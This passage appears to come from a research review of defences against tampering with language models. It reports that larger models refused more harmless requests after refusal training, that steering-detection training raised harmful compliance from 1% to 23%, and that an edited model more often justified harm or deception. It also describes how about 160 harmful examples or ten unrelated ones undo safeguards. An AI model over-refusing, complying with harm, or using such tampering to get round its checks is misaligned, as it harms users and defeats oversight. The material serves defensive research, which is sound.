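The smaller models improved with almost no side effects, but both larger ones refused more harmless requests. On a second test of needless refusals, the rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in the larger Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in the larger Qwen. Requests disguised as computer code remained difficult. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm score for these requests fell only from 0.350 to 0.290, because they produced little harm signal for the training to strengthen.

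The researchers call this "coupling", but the loss has a separate term for each signal, and neither term makes refusal depend directly on harm recognition. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to create that dependence by calculating a weight change that aligns the model's decision to answer with its judgment that a request is safe.

HARC protects against disguised requests but not against people who can change the weights. About 160 harmful training examples were enough to return Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, compared with about 400 for an older method that changes the activations more broadly. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of defence can't work if the model no longer recognises the harm at all. If refusal did depend on harm recognition, an edit to the meaning of *harmful* would affect refusals more directly, which either the hospital's engineer or a tamperer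 might want.

### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

Because steering changes a model's activations, the model might learn to report it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to do this. They added vectors for 500 concepts, such as London, to the activations and trained the models to say whether a concept had been added and which one. Other training examples had random vectors or no added vector.

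On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. No model reported a vector when none had been added. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B had detected only 7.9%. The result varied widely between models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

The models had learned to recognise directions similar to those in their training. When the researchers computed concept vectors in other ways, detection rates were 64% to 96% for vectors with a cosine of about 0.7 or more to the familiar ones, and at most 9% for those with a cosine below 0.3. The main tests also involved only adding vectors, so they don't show whether a model would notice someone removing a harm direction. The method therefore can't serve as a general alarm.

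The training had large side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on general knowledge fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Using the added weights at 90% strength kept detection high but raised these scores only to 58.0% and 33.2%. The training also increased Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers, the trained versions gave those answers more often than the originals did. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the difference arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-32B towards compliance, the trained version's compliance rate on harmful requests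 was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original's. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model computes its report of steering separately from its answer, so the report doesn't correct the answer.

### Auditing a model before and after an edit

All these methods look for a particular kind of change. If the hospital has both the original and the altered model, it can also search for differences that nobody has thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this search:

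1. They group prompts by topic and have both models answer each prompt in free text.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Another language model receives the hypothesis and single answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
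4. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models better than chance.
5. A correction limits the number of false discoveries.

Without the correction, testing 135 false hypotheses at the 5% level would confirm about seven of them by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the m hypotheses from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no difference). It finds the last position i where the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m and accepts every hypothesis up to that position. For example, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the method accepts the first three. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

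In a trial with known differences, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The audit found the persona in every run, even though the researchers excluded prompts about it.

They then used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, and compared the edited model with the original. The table gives averages over three runs. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the hypotheses were no better than guessing.

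| Prompts | Hypotheses proposed | Hypotheses confirmed | Average AUC of confirmed hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0.63 |
| Prompts likely to elicit stereotypes | 50 | 37 | 0.71 |
| Common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 0.71 |

The edited model often drifted from the question to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably affected unrelated topics. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, but its personality and values appeared almost unchanged on a standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

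The ethical change is less certain than the number of confirmed hypotheses suggests. A hypothesis can combine several differences, such as more talk of Albania and more tolerance of deception, and the test could confirm it based on the difference about Albania alone. A language model then summarised the confirmed hypotheses into themes, including the ethical one, but the researchers left testing the themes separately to future work. Until then, the hospital could treat such a theme as a reason to run a specific test of honesty.

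The audit is cheap, at about $0.09 per hypothesis ($18 for all 200), but it finds only differences that its prompts bring out. When the researchers audited a model trained to forget Harry Potter, they confirmed about ten differences using prompts likely to elicit stereotypes, but none using prompts about personality and values. Because the audit samples typical answers, it can also miss rare failures, including ones that a tamperer designed to appear only in unusual circumstances.

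### Making open models harder to tamper with

Safeguards that resist changes to the weights would reduce the need for detection, but developers have had limited success in building them. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, describes a large gap between the claims made for defences and independent results. Papers that propose defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred.

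Some defences try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these methods often hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading ones.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that there would be less to recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes how much this helps. A model trained without certain harmful documents can still have related knowledge that makes their content easy to learn. How quickly it learns also depends on how its weights represent its calculations. The researchers gave an unfiltered model similar apparent resistance just by changing that representation, so the filtering may have contributed little or nothing.

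Filtering training data would be a poor defence for value words. A developer can leave out documents about making weapons, but a model has to represent harm to recognise a harmful request, and anyone with the weights can try to change that representation.

Buyers also have little information about how well a particular model resists tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing models against fine-tuning, steering, model editing and other changes. Most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no such tests. Its researchers knew of only one exception, gpt-oss, which OpenAI reported testing against hostile fine-tuning before release.
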